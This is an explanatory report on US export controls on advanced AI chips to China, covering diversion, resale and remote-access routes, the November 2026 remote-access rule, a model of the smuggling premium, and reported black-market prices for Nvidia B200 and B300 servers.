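# The black market for frontier AI chips and whether export controls can keep pace with better hardware

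## What US chip controls forbid and how banned chips still reach buyers

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of its most capable AI chips to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse. The rules now also cover Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A black market supplies some of the banned chips. Middlemen buy servers in one country, often legally, and smuggle them into another. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that they had moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand high-end chips into China by the end of 2025.

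Some people argue that chip smuggling will inevitably defeat export controls. Each generation of chips does more than the last, so it is worth more to buyers who are barred from having it, and eventually smuggling will become too profitable for customs officers and prosecutors to stop. Judging this argument requires knowing exactly what the rules forbid, because a Chinese firm can get computing done on American chips in several ways, and only some of them are illegal.

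### Chips, servers and two units of measure

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, and an accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once. The chips that matter most here are, in order of release, Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. The last two belong to a generation called Blackwell.

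A large AI model does not fit in one chip's memory, so it is split across several chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, faster than an ordinary network allows. Nvidia therefore sells many of its data-centre chips on boards of eight, joined by very fast direct links, and manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell build servers around these boards. Nvidia also sells whole racks in which 72 chips work as one unit. As a result, large-scale smugglers mostly trade in servers rather than loose chips.

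Two units measure the total computing power of such hardware. Researchers often use one of them, the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI defines it by dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means that the count excludes any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and counts as 1 H100e, so a chip that performs 4,500 trillion counts as about 2.3.

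US rules use total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula: twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers. The doubling is there because one multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For the H100, with the rate in trillions per second:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

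Weighting operations by bit length makes TPP comparable across kinds of arithmetic. An H100 runs 16-bit operations at about half the speed of 8-bit ones, but each counts double, so its TPP is the same for both. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times that of an H100, and a B300 has about 54,000, or 3.4 times. H100e and TPP may not agree on every chip, because only the H100e is tied to 8-bit arithmetic.

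### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, released the first of the rules on 7 October 2022. That rule restricted advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers and some chip-making equipment, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary from the time by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

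A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covered more chips and more countries. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

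In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, although the text remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

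Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the earlier US limits on exports to China, and by Epoch AI's count China had imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China. BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, agreeing to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Sales to China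 must not take foundry capacity away from American orders, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the shipments must pass third-party testing before they leave the United States.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, so the rule gave China a legal way to buy the level of processing performance that the controls had denied it for three years. Blackwell chips remained banned.

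### Four routes to American computing power

Buyers can lawfully own the chips only if the sale is licensed. Since January 2026, they have been able to buy the H200 and comparable chips if BIS approves the particular sale. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for anything stronger, and that this applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they take delivery.

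Diversion means sending a lawfully bought chip to a destination or user that no licence covers. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers from a manufacturer, says it will run them in its own data centre, and then sends them to China, directly or through brokers. The first sale may look legal, but the onward shipment is illegal because US rules still apply to the hardware after it is sold, including to re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Epoch AI reports that in the largest case so far, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees directed servers to a pass-through company that could not store or use most of what it ordered. From here on, "smuggling" means the whole process from diversion to delivery.

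Once the chips are in China, they enter a resale market. The US claims authority over these resales, but Chinese law does not prohibit them, and dealers advertise the chips. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. A firm that buys from one of them may break no Chinese law, even though someone earlier in the chain must have broken US law to get the chip there. Epoch AI treats diversion and resale as two views of the same flow, since nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both.

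The fourth route, remote access, involves no shipment to China. The customer rents time on chips that stay in another company's data centre, usually in another country. For years this was lawful for almost any Chinese firm not on a sanctions list. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of a calculation, not goods, software or technology. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described the arrangement as generally permitted, and it left rented computing out of its smuggling estimate.

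Companies built data centres to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking well above what would be expected for their economies, according to National Law Review. Some of those chips were probably diverted to China, but firms that could rent them legally had less reason to risk buying diverted ones.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS targeted both practices in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on 16 November and effective from 19 November. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comment period ends, which in this case lasts 60 days.

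Its main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review worked out what that means in hardware:

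| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit applies to total computing power rather than the number of chips, so it does not loosen as hardware improves. It is also low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

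Several details make the limit harder to dodge. Capacity counts together across "linked" data centres that share work as one system, even if the link is purely digital. A customer from a permitted country still counts if it trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own licence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, and if the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. However, the limit excludes systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. It also doesn't cover computing rented inside the United States, since nobody has exported the chips.

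Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". It is unclear how firmly this binds them, because BIS did not identify the prohibition that would make such a licence necessary, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all parts of the rule, since the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

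BIS also declared that some of this renting had already been illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now says those words always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. This older control has no 12-million floor, so a small facility that rents mainly to one Chinese firm could fall under it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Most of the industry thought large-scale renting was lawful between 2023 and 2026, and the question will stay open until a court or BIS settles it.

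To curb diversion, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS will decide case by case and will consider how well each country controls its own exports. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports every transaction to BIS monthly. The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so an American operator that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from a site in Malaysia is still subject to the remote-access limit. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it has threatened measures up to import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

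In July 2026 the United States raised the United Arab Emirates to its most trusted export category, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nonetheless lists a licence requirement for chips going there, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the Emirates' treatment as favourable and attributes it to the earlier rule. The two firms' accounts are compatible if only approved parties receive the favourable treatment, which seems the most likely reading.

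The rule also narrows the ways a foreign foundry can make advanced chips for Chinese designers and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls on national security grounds. It described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In the November 2026 rule, the bureau lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears, and states that it aims to "undermine" the ability of companies in the restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips.

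The record of US chip controls suggests that they aim to hinder China's development of advanced AI more than to prevent it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a further set of controls in December 2024 as aimed at "delaying" that development. The government also licenses the H200 up to half of American sales and leaves Chinese firms free to rent several hundred H100s at a time, which it would hardly do if it wanted total denial. These rules ration computing power and so raise its cost, though official statements dwell less on that effect. A firm that cannot order B200s from Nvidia must pay a smuggler's markup, rent in small lots, or do the same work on a larger number of weaker chips.

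How much smuggling it would take to defeat the controls depends on which of these aims they are judged by. If the aim is to keep China some distance behind, the controls can work despite leaks, as long as the smuggled chips are few or expensive enough. If the aim were to stop anyone in China from training a certain kind of model at all, a single large enough shipment could defeat it.

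## Why more capable chips might raise illicit demand

The claim that better hardware will defeat export controls rests on four premises:

1. A more capable chip is worth more to a buyer who cannot get it legally.
2. The higher price that such a buyer will pay draws more people and money into smuggling.
3. Each smuggled chip carries more computing power than its predecessors did.
4. Enforcement grows more slowly than the profits and the computing power at stake.

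If all four hold, chip restrictions weaken as hardware improves, even if nobody changes the rules. Newer chips almost certainly carry more computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by about 62% a year from the mid-2000s to 2025. It is much less clear that buyers will pay a higher premium for a faster chip.

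### Where the argument comes from

Two papers from October 2023 set out most of the reasoning. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed seven factors that would affect the amount of smuggling. They included the cost of smuggling, the supply of legal chips, the politics of the Chinese party-state and the priority American officials gave to enforcement. The paper put most weight on two others: the gap in quality between the chips China could buy legally and those it could not, and how much Chinese buyers were willing to spend.

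Grunewald and Aird expected the performance gap between chips below and above the export threshold to grow, because the October 2022 rules had fixed that threshold. Chips below it could not get much faster, while chips above it kept improving. They cited an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

Later that month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a shorter paper that built on this work, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The smugglers of 2023 seemed to be mostly independent entrepreneurs, but the paper gave three reasons to expect larger, more organised efforts. AI would become a higher priority for the Chinese state, industry and military. The gap between legal and banned chips would widen. Smugglers would also have more chances to divert controlled chips as more of them went into service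 around the world. The last reason concerns supply and would hold even if buyers offered no more than before.

The trade was still tiny, and CNAS guessed that hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands, of controlled chips would reach China in 2023. It expected Chinese buyers and their agents to obtain thousands to tens of thousands a year if they made a concerted effort. Epoch AI later judged that the prediction of larger-scale smuggling "appears to have been borne out", and its own estimates for 2024 and 2025 are well above that range.

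CNAS was right that smuggling would grow, but this does not show that better hardware caused the growth. In the same month, BIS banned the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia had been selling to China. Epoch AI attributes part of the later growth in smuggling to changes in the controls. In a second CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) say that incentives to smuggle rose substantially when BIS tightened the rules and AI companies began planning much larger data centres.

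Grunewald and Fist offered four lines of argument that smuggling had become large:

- Chinese firms had a long record of evading American export rules. Shipments of American chips from China to Russia, for instance, rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions.
- Chinese AI companies had strong incentives to get American chips, which were faster, more plentiful and better supported by software than Chinese ones.
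- Six news outlets had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling.
- The authors themselves found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Only the point about incentives bears on whether better chips raise demand. Its main evidence is that just two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips. This shows a strong preference for American hardware, but not necessarily for smuggled hardware, because Chinese firms could legally buy many American chips when they trained those models.

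The same authors also support the premise about enforcement, estimating that smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS could spend on enforcing the AI chip controls. Yet none of these papers concludes that the controls must fail. Grunewald and Aird put the chance that a determined effort would bring in more than 25,000 chips in 2025 at about one in five, and thought their six proposed reforms would cut it to one in twenty or less.

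### The most a buyer will pay

A simple model shows when better hardware raises the premium. Suppose a Chinese firm needs some computing done and the cheapest legal way to do it costs *p* per unit. That might mean buying weaker American chips, buying Chinese chips or renting time abroad. Outside China, the same unit costs *c* on the newest hardware. A smuggled chip that supplies *K* units saves the firm *p* × *K*, so the firm will pay no more than that for it. Outside China the chip sells for *c* × *K*. The smuggling premium is the price inside the restricted country divided by the price outside, so its upper limit is:

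maximum premium = (*p* × *K*) / (*c* × *K*) = *p* / *c*

The size of the chip, *K*, cancels out of the ratio between the most the firm will pay for a smuggled chip and the chip's price outside China. Suppose a unit of computing costs $30,000 inside China and $20,000 outside. The firm will pay up to $30,000 for a smuggled chip that provides one unit, or 1.5 times the outside price. If Nvidia releases a chip that does twice as much and costs twice as much, the firm will pay up to $60,000 for it, which is still 1.5 times the outside price. The smuggler's maximum markup doubles from $10,000 to $20,000 per chip but stays at $10,000 per unit of computing.

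The premium rises only if *c* falls faster than *p*. If *c* drops by 30% in a year, from $20,000 to $14,000, and *p* stays at $30,000, the limit rises 43%, from 1.5 to about 2.14. The table shows how strongly the limit depends on *p*.

| Yearly fall in *c* | Yearly fall in *p* | Yearly change in maximum premium | Premium after five years, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | +43% | 5.9 |
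| 30% | 15% | +21% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30% | none | 1.0 |
| 30% | 40% | −14% | 0.5 |

A 30% fall in *c* is realistic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar has risen by 40.8% a year, so the cost per unit of performance has fallen by about 29% a year. They caution that their price data are incomplete because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for these chips.

Changes in *p* are harder to predict. A fixed performance threshold limits how fast a legal chip can be, but not how cheap it can become. Chinese manufacturers can also improve their own chips, and the US government can allow exports of better ones. The argument that hardware progress defeats controls depends on *p* falling slowly for many years, which faster American chips don't guarantee.

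The ratio *p*/*c* is also only an upper limit. If many smugglers compete, they will push the price down towards their costs, which may be low. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers using shell companies to place small orders would need to add about 25% to the price of a chip to break even, while those running real cloud companies as fronts would need to add about 3%. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest how buyers could pay far less than they would be willing to. This may have happened in 2024, when, according to Grunewald and Fist, press reports suggested that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States.

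Two other costs make the ratio approximate. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar. A new chip is therefore more attractive when electricity is counted than on price alone. However, a smuggled server comes without service or support from Nvidia, so a buyer should pay less for it.

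### Capability matters less than the gap to the alternative

The ceiling depends heavily on which legal chip is the alternative. In a comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the weakened H20 but costs several times as much, so it provides 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. Against the H200, which BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider for export, the ratio is 2.57.

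If Chinese firms could freely buy the H200, the most they would pay for a smuggled B300 would halve. At the historical rate of progress, chipmakers would need about two years to restore the gap. The gap has moved in jumps as officials banned some chips and permitted others, rather than widening steadily as Grunewald and Aird expected. But permission alone does not lower *p*. As of April 2026, months after the policy changed, no H200s had shipped to China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

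A very capable legal chip could nearly remove the premium on smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As, scaled-down Blackwell chips proposed for the Chinese market, would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. In the model, buyers with unrestricted access to B30As would pay a premium of at most about 1.2 for smuggled B300s, however fast the B300 was.

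The gain from a better chip also depends on the kind of work. TPP is a chip's highest score at any bit length, and the B300 reaches its 56,000 with 4-bit arithmetic (14,000 trillion operations per second times 4 bits). A developer who trains a model with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gains less than the 23.6-fold and 5.16-fold figures suggest.

Other jobs, often including running a finished model for users, depend mainly on how fast a chip can read from memory. Across Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory speed per dollar has improved by only 7.8% a year, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic. For a buyer whose work is limited by memory speed, hardware progress would raise the maximum premium by about 8% a year rather than 41% if *p* stayed constant.

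The early history of the controls fits this account. The H100 was a large advance on earlier chips, but Chinese firms could legally buy the H800, which was nearly as good. Grunewald and Aird guessed there would have been almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if Nvidia had supplied enough of the weakened versions. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when BIS banned those versions. Journalists had hardly begun to look by then, so this is weak support. But demand for smuggled B200s also rose in 2025 after the US restricted the H20, and eased after it promised to license the H20 again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

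A buyer cut off from a more capable chip will pay a higher price for it, but whether the premium also rises depends on what else the buyer can get. Smugglers still have a reason to prefer newer hardware. At the same percentage premium, they earn more on each server when servers cost more, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices have risen by 14.8% a year.

### When AI itself becomes more valuable

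Chinese firms might pay more for banned chips simply because AI earns them more money. Grunewald and Aird treated this separately from hardware progress, although people often combine the two because better chips help to produce better AI. They noted that China's willingness to spend could jump if its leaders decided to pursue artificial general intelligence, and could fall if the economy slowed.

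In the model, *v* is what a unit of computing is worth to the buyer, and *p* is the price of the legal alternative. A firm will pay at most *v* for a smuggled unit, or the lower of *v* and *p* if it can get the legal alternative. When AI becomes more profitable, *v* rises, and some firms that previously found computing too expensive start buying. If legal supply is limited, these new buyers also bid up *p*.

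In early 2026, the price of a B300 server in China nearly doubled within months, although the chip had not changed. Industry sources quoted by The Standard attributed the increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Three Chinese model developers had reported that use of their models in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level.

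Illicit demand could keep growing even if chips stopped improving, as long as AI services kept gaining customers, and it could shrink while chips improved quickly if AI proved less profitable than investors hope. A worldwide AI boom also raises prices outside China, which limits its effect on the premium. The American price of the same B300 server, for example, rose by about a tenth over those months.

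### Training runs without a practical substitute

The model does not hold if no legal alternative can do the job. Without *p* to cap the price, the buyer will pay up to the full value of the result. This is most likely with the largest training runs. CNAS put the number of chips needed to develop a leading general-purpose model in 2023 at thousands or even tens of thousands, and those chips must work together for weeks or months. A more capable chip may be worth far more to such a buyer because it makes an otherwise impossible project feasible.

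Such buyers may be held back more by access to chips than by money. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Renting computing abroad only partly solves this, because the November 2026 rule's limit on it is high enough for all of a small firm's work but too low for a firm planning a leading model.

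It is less clear how often developers lack a substitute. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Grunewald and Fist describe as 10 to 30% less powerful than the unrestricted versions. CNAS also notes that a developer could in theory use older chips, at greater cost and over a longer time. Measured by TPP, it would take about 236,000 H20s to match 10,000 B300s. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, so the country had enough, but a single company would have struggled to collect that many, power them and connect them into one system. Illicit demand therefore usually depends on how much delay and expense a developer will accept before turning to smugglers.

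### Who buys

Most known buyers are not training the world's largest models. According to Epoch AI, one dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Orders of that size suit smaller AI developers and data-centre operators. One of the largest documented orders, for 2,400 H100s, came from a Chinese electrical appliance company. The company may have planned to rent out the computing power or resell the chips, since an appliance maker would rarely need that many for its own products.

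Data-centre suppliers take part in the trade directly. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes social media groups that match supply and demand among these suppliers and hundreds of traders. Start-ups often want hardware that is cheaper than a full server. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, says AI start-ups are especially drawn to the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

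Universities and research institutes buy banned chips too. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that such institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts. The number is small, but it covers only six months and only the chips named in the documents.

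Before the export controls covered China as a whole, Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had acquired American chips despite restrictions on those users, according to a 2022 analysis cited by Grunewald and Fist. Such buyers probably have fewer legal alternatives than a start-up, since a foreign cloud company may refuse to serve them and they may not want to run secret work on its machines. Their *p* would then be higher, so they would pay more for the same chip.

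A dealer in Shenzhen told the *Washington Post* that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, according to The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia*. Another dealer said that demand becomes very low above a certain price. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that Russia also received nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

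China's largest technology companies have long appeared more cautious. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for the weakened chips that Nvidia could legally sell them. They could also rent at scale abroad, which lowered their *p*, and they had more to lose from US sanctions. Beijing was also pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In April 2026, Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies still avoided holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of sanctions. That caution concerns ownership more than use, so a large company could still add to the demand for smuggled chips by renting servers from a smaller Chinese operator that had bought them.

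## What banned chips cost in China and what the premium measures

In late 2025, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China (roughly $590,000), not much more than the American price. A year later, dealers were asking around 22 million yuan for the same machine. Smuggled chips can become more expensive for several reasons, only some of which relate to their quality, so the increase alone doesn't show that Chinese buyers will pay almost anything for the best hardware.

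The usual measure is the smuggling premium, which is a chip's price inside the restricted country divided by its price outside. Both prices are uncertain, so published premiums for the same server differ by a factor of two or three.

### Prices from 2023 to late 2026

Nearly all the known prices come from journalists who talked to dealers. In 2023, vendors quoted one would-be buyer HK$150,000 ($19,150) for an A100 card with no warranty or support, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechPowerUp. A year later, banned chips were so plentiful that renting them cost less in China than in the United States. The *Financial Times* found Chinese data centres charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Measured as the ratio of Chinese to US rent, the premium was 0.6, even though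 the controls had been in force since 2022.

By July 2025, buyers were paying a premium for the newer Blackwell chips. The *Financial Times* put the price of an eight-chip B200 server at 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the American price, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia began shipping the B300 that September. Industry sources told Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million by the end of April 2026. The *Financial Times* then found prices above 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. In October it reported a sale at about $2.8 million, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

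Two newspapers reported even higher prices around the end of November. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a *Washington Post* correspondent heard quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million at the Huaqiangbei electronics market in Shenzhen. Three resellers told the *South China Morning Post* that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier. A market commentary reposted on the website Freedom Bunker repeated that report.

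| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price outside China, same report | Premium | Original reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | $280,000 to $330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | *Financial Times* |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 | Reuters |
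| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | *Financial Times* |
| October 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | *Financial Times* |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3 to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0 to 6.8 | *Washington Post* |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 | *South China Morning Post* |

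The dollar figures are approximate because the reports converted yuan at different rates. At the 6.83 yuan to the dollar that Reuters used in April, 22 million yuan is $3.2 million rather than $3 million.

### Which American price to use

The last two rows describe nearly the same Chinese price in the same weeks, yet one premium is about twice the other. The difference lies almost entirely in the American price. Here is what a $3 million server implies under each of the published figures:

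| Price outside China | Source of the figure | Premium on a $3 million server |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | *Financial Times*, June 2026 | 7.5 |
| $500,000 to $600,000 | *Washington Post*, November 2026 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| $770,000 to $1.2 million | *South China Morning Post*, November 2026 | 2.5 to 3.9 |

The 7.5 ratio is too high because it comes from dividing a November price by a June one. By October the *Financial Times* was itself using about $600,000 as the price abroad. Excluding the 7.5 ratio, the premium in late November was somewhere between 2.5 and 6.

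Part of the remaining spread comes from real differences between machines. Eight-chip servers come from many manufacturers, with different processors, storage and amounts of memory. Lupa.cz's *Toto je důvod, proč zdražují RAMky, grafiky, disky či mobily*, a Czech article from December 2025, reported that computer memory prices had risen in recent months, in some cases doubling or more. An American listing at $1.2 million may therefore be for a better-equipped server than one at $500,000, or the seller may have stock to deliver immediately.

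Large customers also pay less than listings suggest. The *Wall Street Journal* tracked 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips that were sold to an Indonesian telecoms company for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. That is about $43,000 a chip, or $350,000 for eight. The racks held an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300 and the sale was in 2025, so the figure is only a rough guide to bulk prices.

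The right American price to use depends on what the premium is meant to measure. Dividing the Chinese price by what an American start-up pays for one server measures how much the controls cost a Chinese start-up that wants one server. Dividing it by what the smuggler paid, which may be a bulk price, measures the smuggler's margin. The second ratio will usually be higher, and journalists rarely specify which one they mean.

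TechRadar calls the $600,000 machine a "rack", but a full rack of 72 B300s cost just over $3 million in December 2025, according to Lupa.cz. The $2.8 million that Chinese dealers were asking in November 2026 must therefore be for an eight-chip server, which makes it about as expensive as a full rack was elsewhere a year before.

### Quotes are not sales

Most of the 2026 prices are asking prices, and nobody knows how many buyers paid them. The *New York Post* could not verify the offers it found on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times. A scammer can quote any price because he has no server to deliver. A middleman adds a margin to someone else's asking price, and if several middlemen offer the same server, it can look like several servers.

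When the *Washington Post* visited Shenzhen, a seller named Wu had to make a few calls before he could quote a price of around $3 million. He said his chips came from Hong Kong but did not seem to know where they had been before that. He may well have been able to deliver, but his quote was probably another dealer's price plus his own cut.

A quoted price is even less informative when the seller has no stock. One Shenzhen reseller told the *South China Morning Post* that he had not had any B300 servers to sell or lease for a long time. Two others said delivery took several weeks or longer. Buyers might have paid more than 22 million yuan if they needed a server immediately, or less if they were willing to haggle.

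The evidence from 2025 is firmer. The *Financial Times* based its July report on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people directly involved in the deals. It estimated that one company, Gate of the Era, had sold several hundred servers for almost $400 million in total. The premium of about 1.5 for that month is therefore based partly on real transactions.

One piece of evidence from 2026 also doesn't depend on dealers. Bloomberg traced a 72-chip rack of GB300s, which combine B300s with Nvidia processors, to a data centre in Shanghai and found that a local firm had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Freedom Bunker. The loan comes to about $194,000 a chip, more than four times the per-chip price of such a rack outside China in December 2025. Loans are usually smaller than the collateral's resale value, so the bank may have valued the chips at more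 than that. It may also have relied on the borrower's other assets, in which case the loan is weaker evidence of the chips' value, though it still makes a large premium more plausible.

The missing warranty has the opposite effect, making the premium understate scarcity. Without Nvidia's support, a Chinese buyer who pays $3 million gets a worse product than an American who pays $600,000. A supported server in China would presumably cost even more.

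### What a price rise can and cannot show

The price of smuggled chips can rise because buyers want more of them or because enforcement has cut the supply. More chips get through in the first case and fewer in the second, so a higher price alone isn't enough to tell whether the controls are working.

A fivefold increase in the price of smuggled servers could accompany a collapse in smuggling, a moderate decline or no decline, depending on how much Chinese buyers' total spending on them grew. If spending stayed the same, buyers could get only a fifth as many servers. If it tripled, they could get three-fifths as many, and if it grew fivefold, they could get the same number as before.

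Nobody publishes statistics on smuggled servers, so the best clues about quantity are sellers' accounts of their stock. In July 2025, some sellers said chips were as easy to find as fish at a seafood market, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 2026, the Shenzhen reseller could offer only the H200, H100 and A100, and another trader said the remaining supply might run out in two or three months. These accounts fit a fall in supply better than a surge in demand alone, but they are weak evidence because dealers can help close a sale by saying that stock is running out.

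### The same chip at five times the price

The price of a B300 in yuan rose 5.5-fold between late 2025 and November 2026. The chip was the same, so better hardware cannot explain any of the increase. The number of servers smugglers could supply, the alternatives available to buyers, or the amount buyers could earn from computing must have changed.

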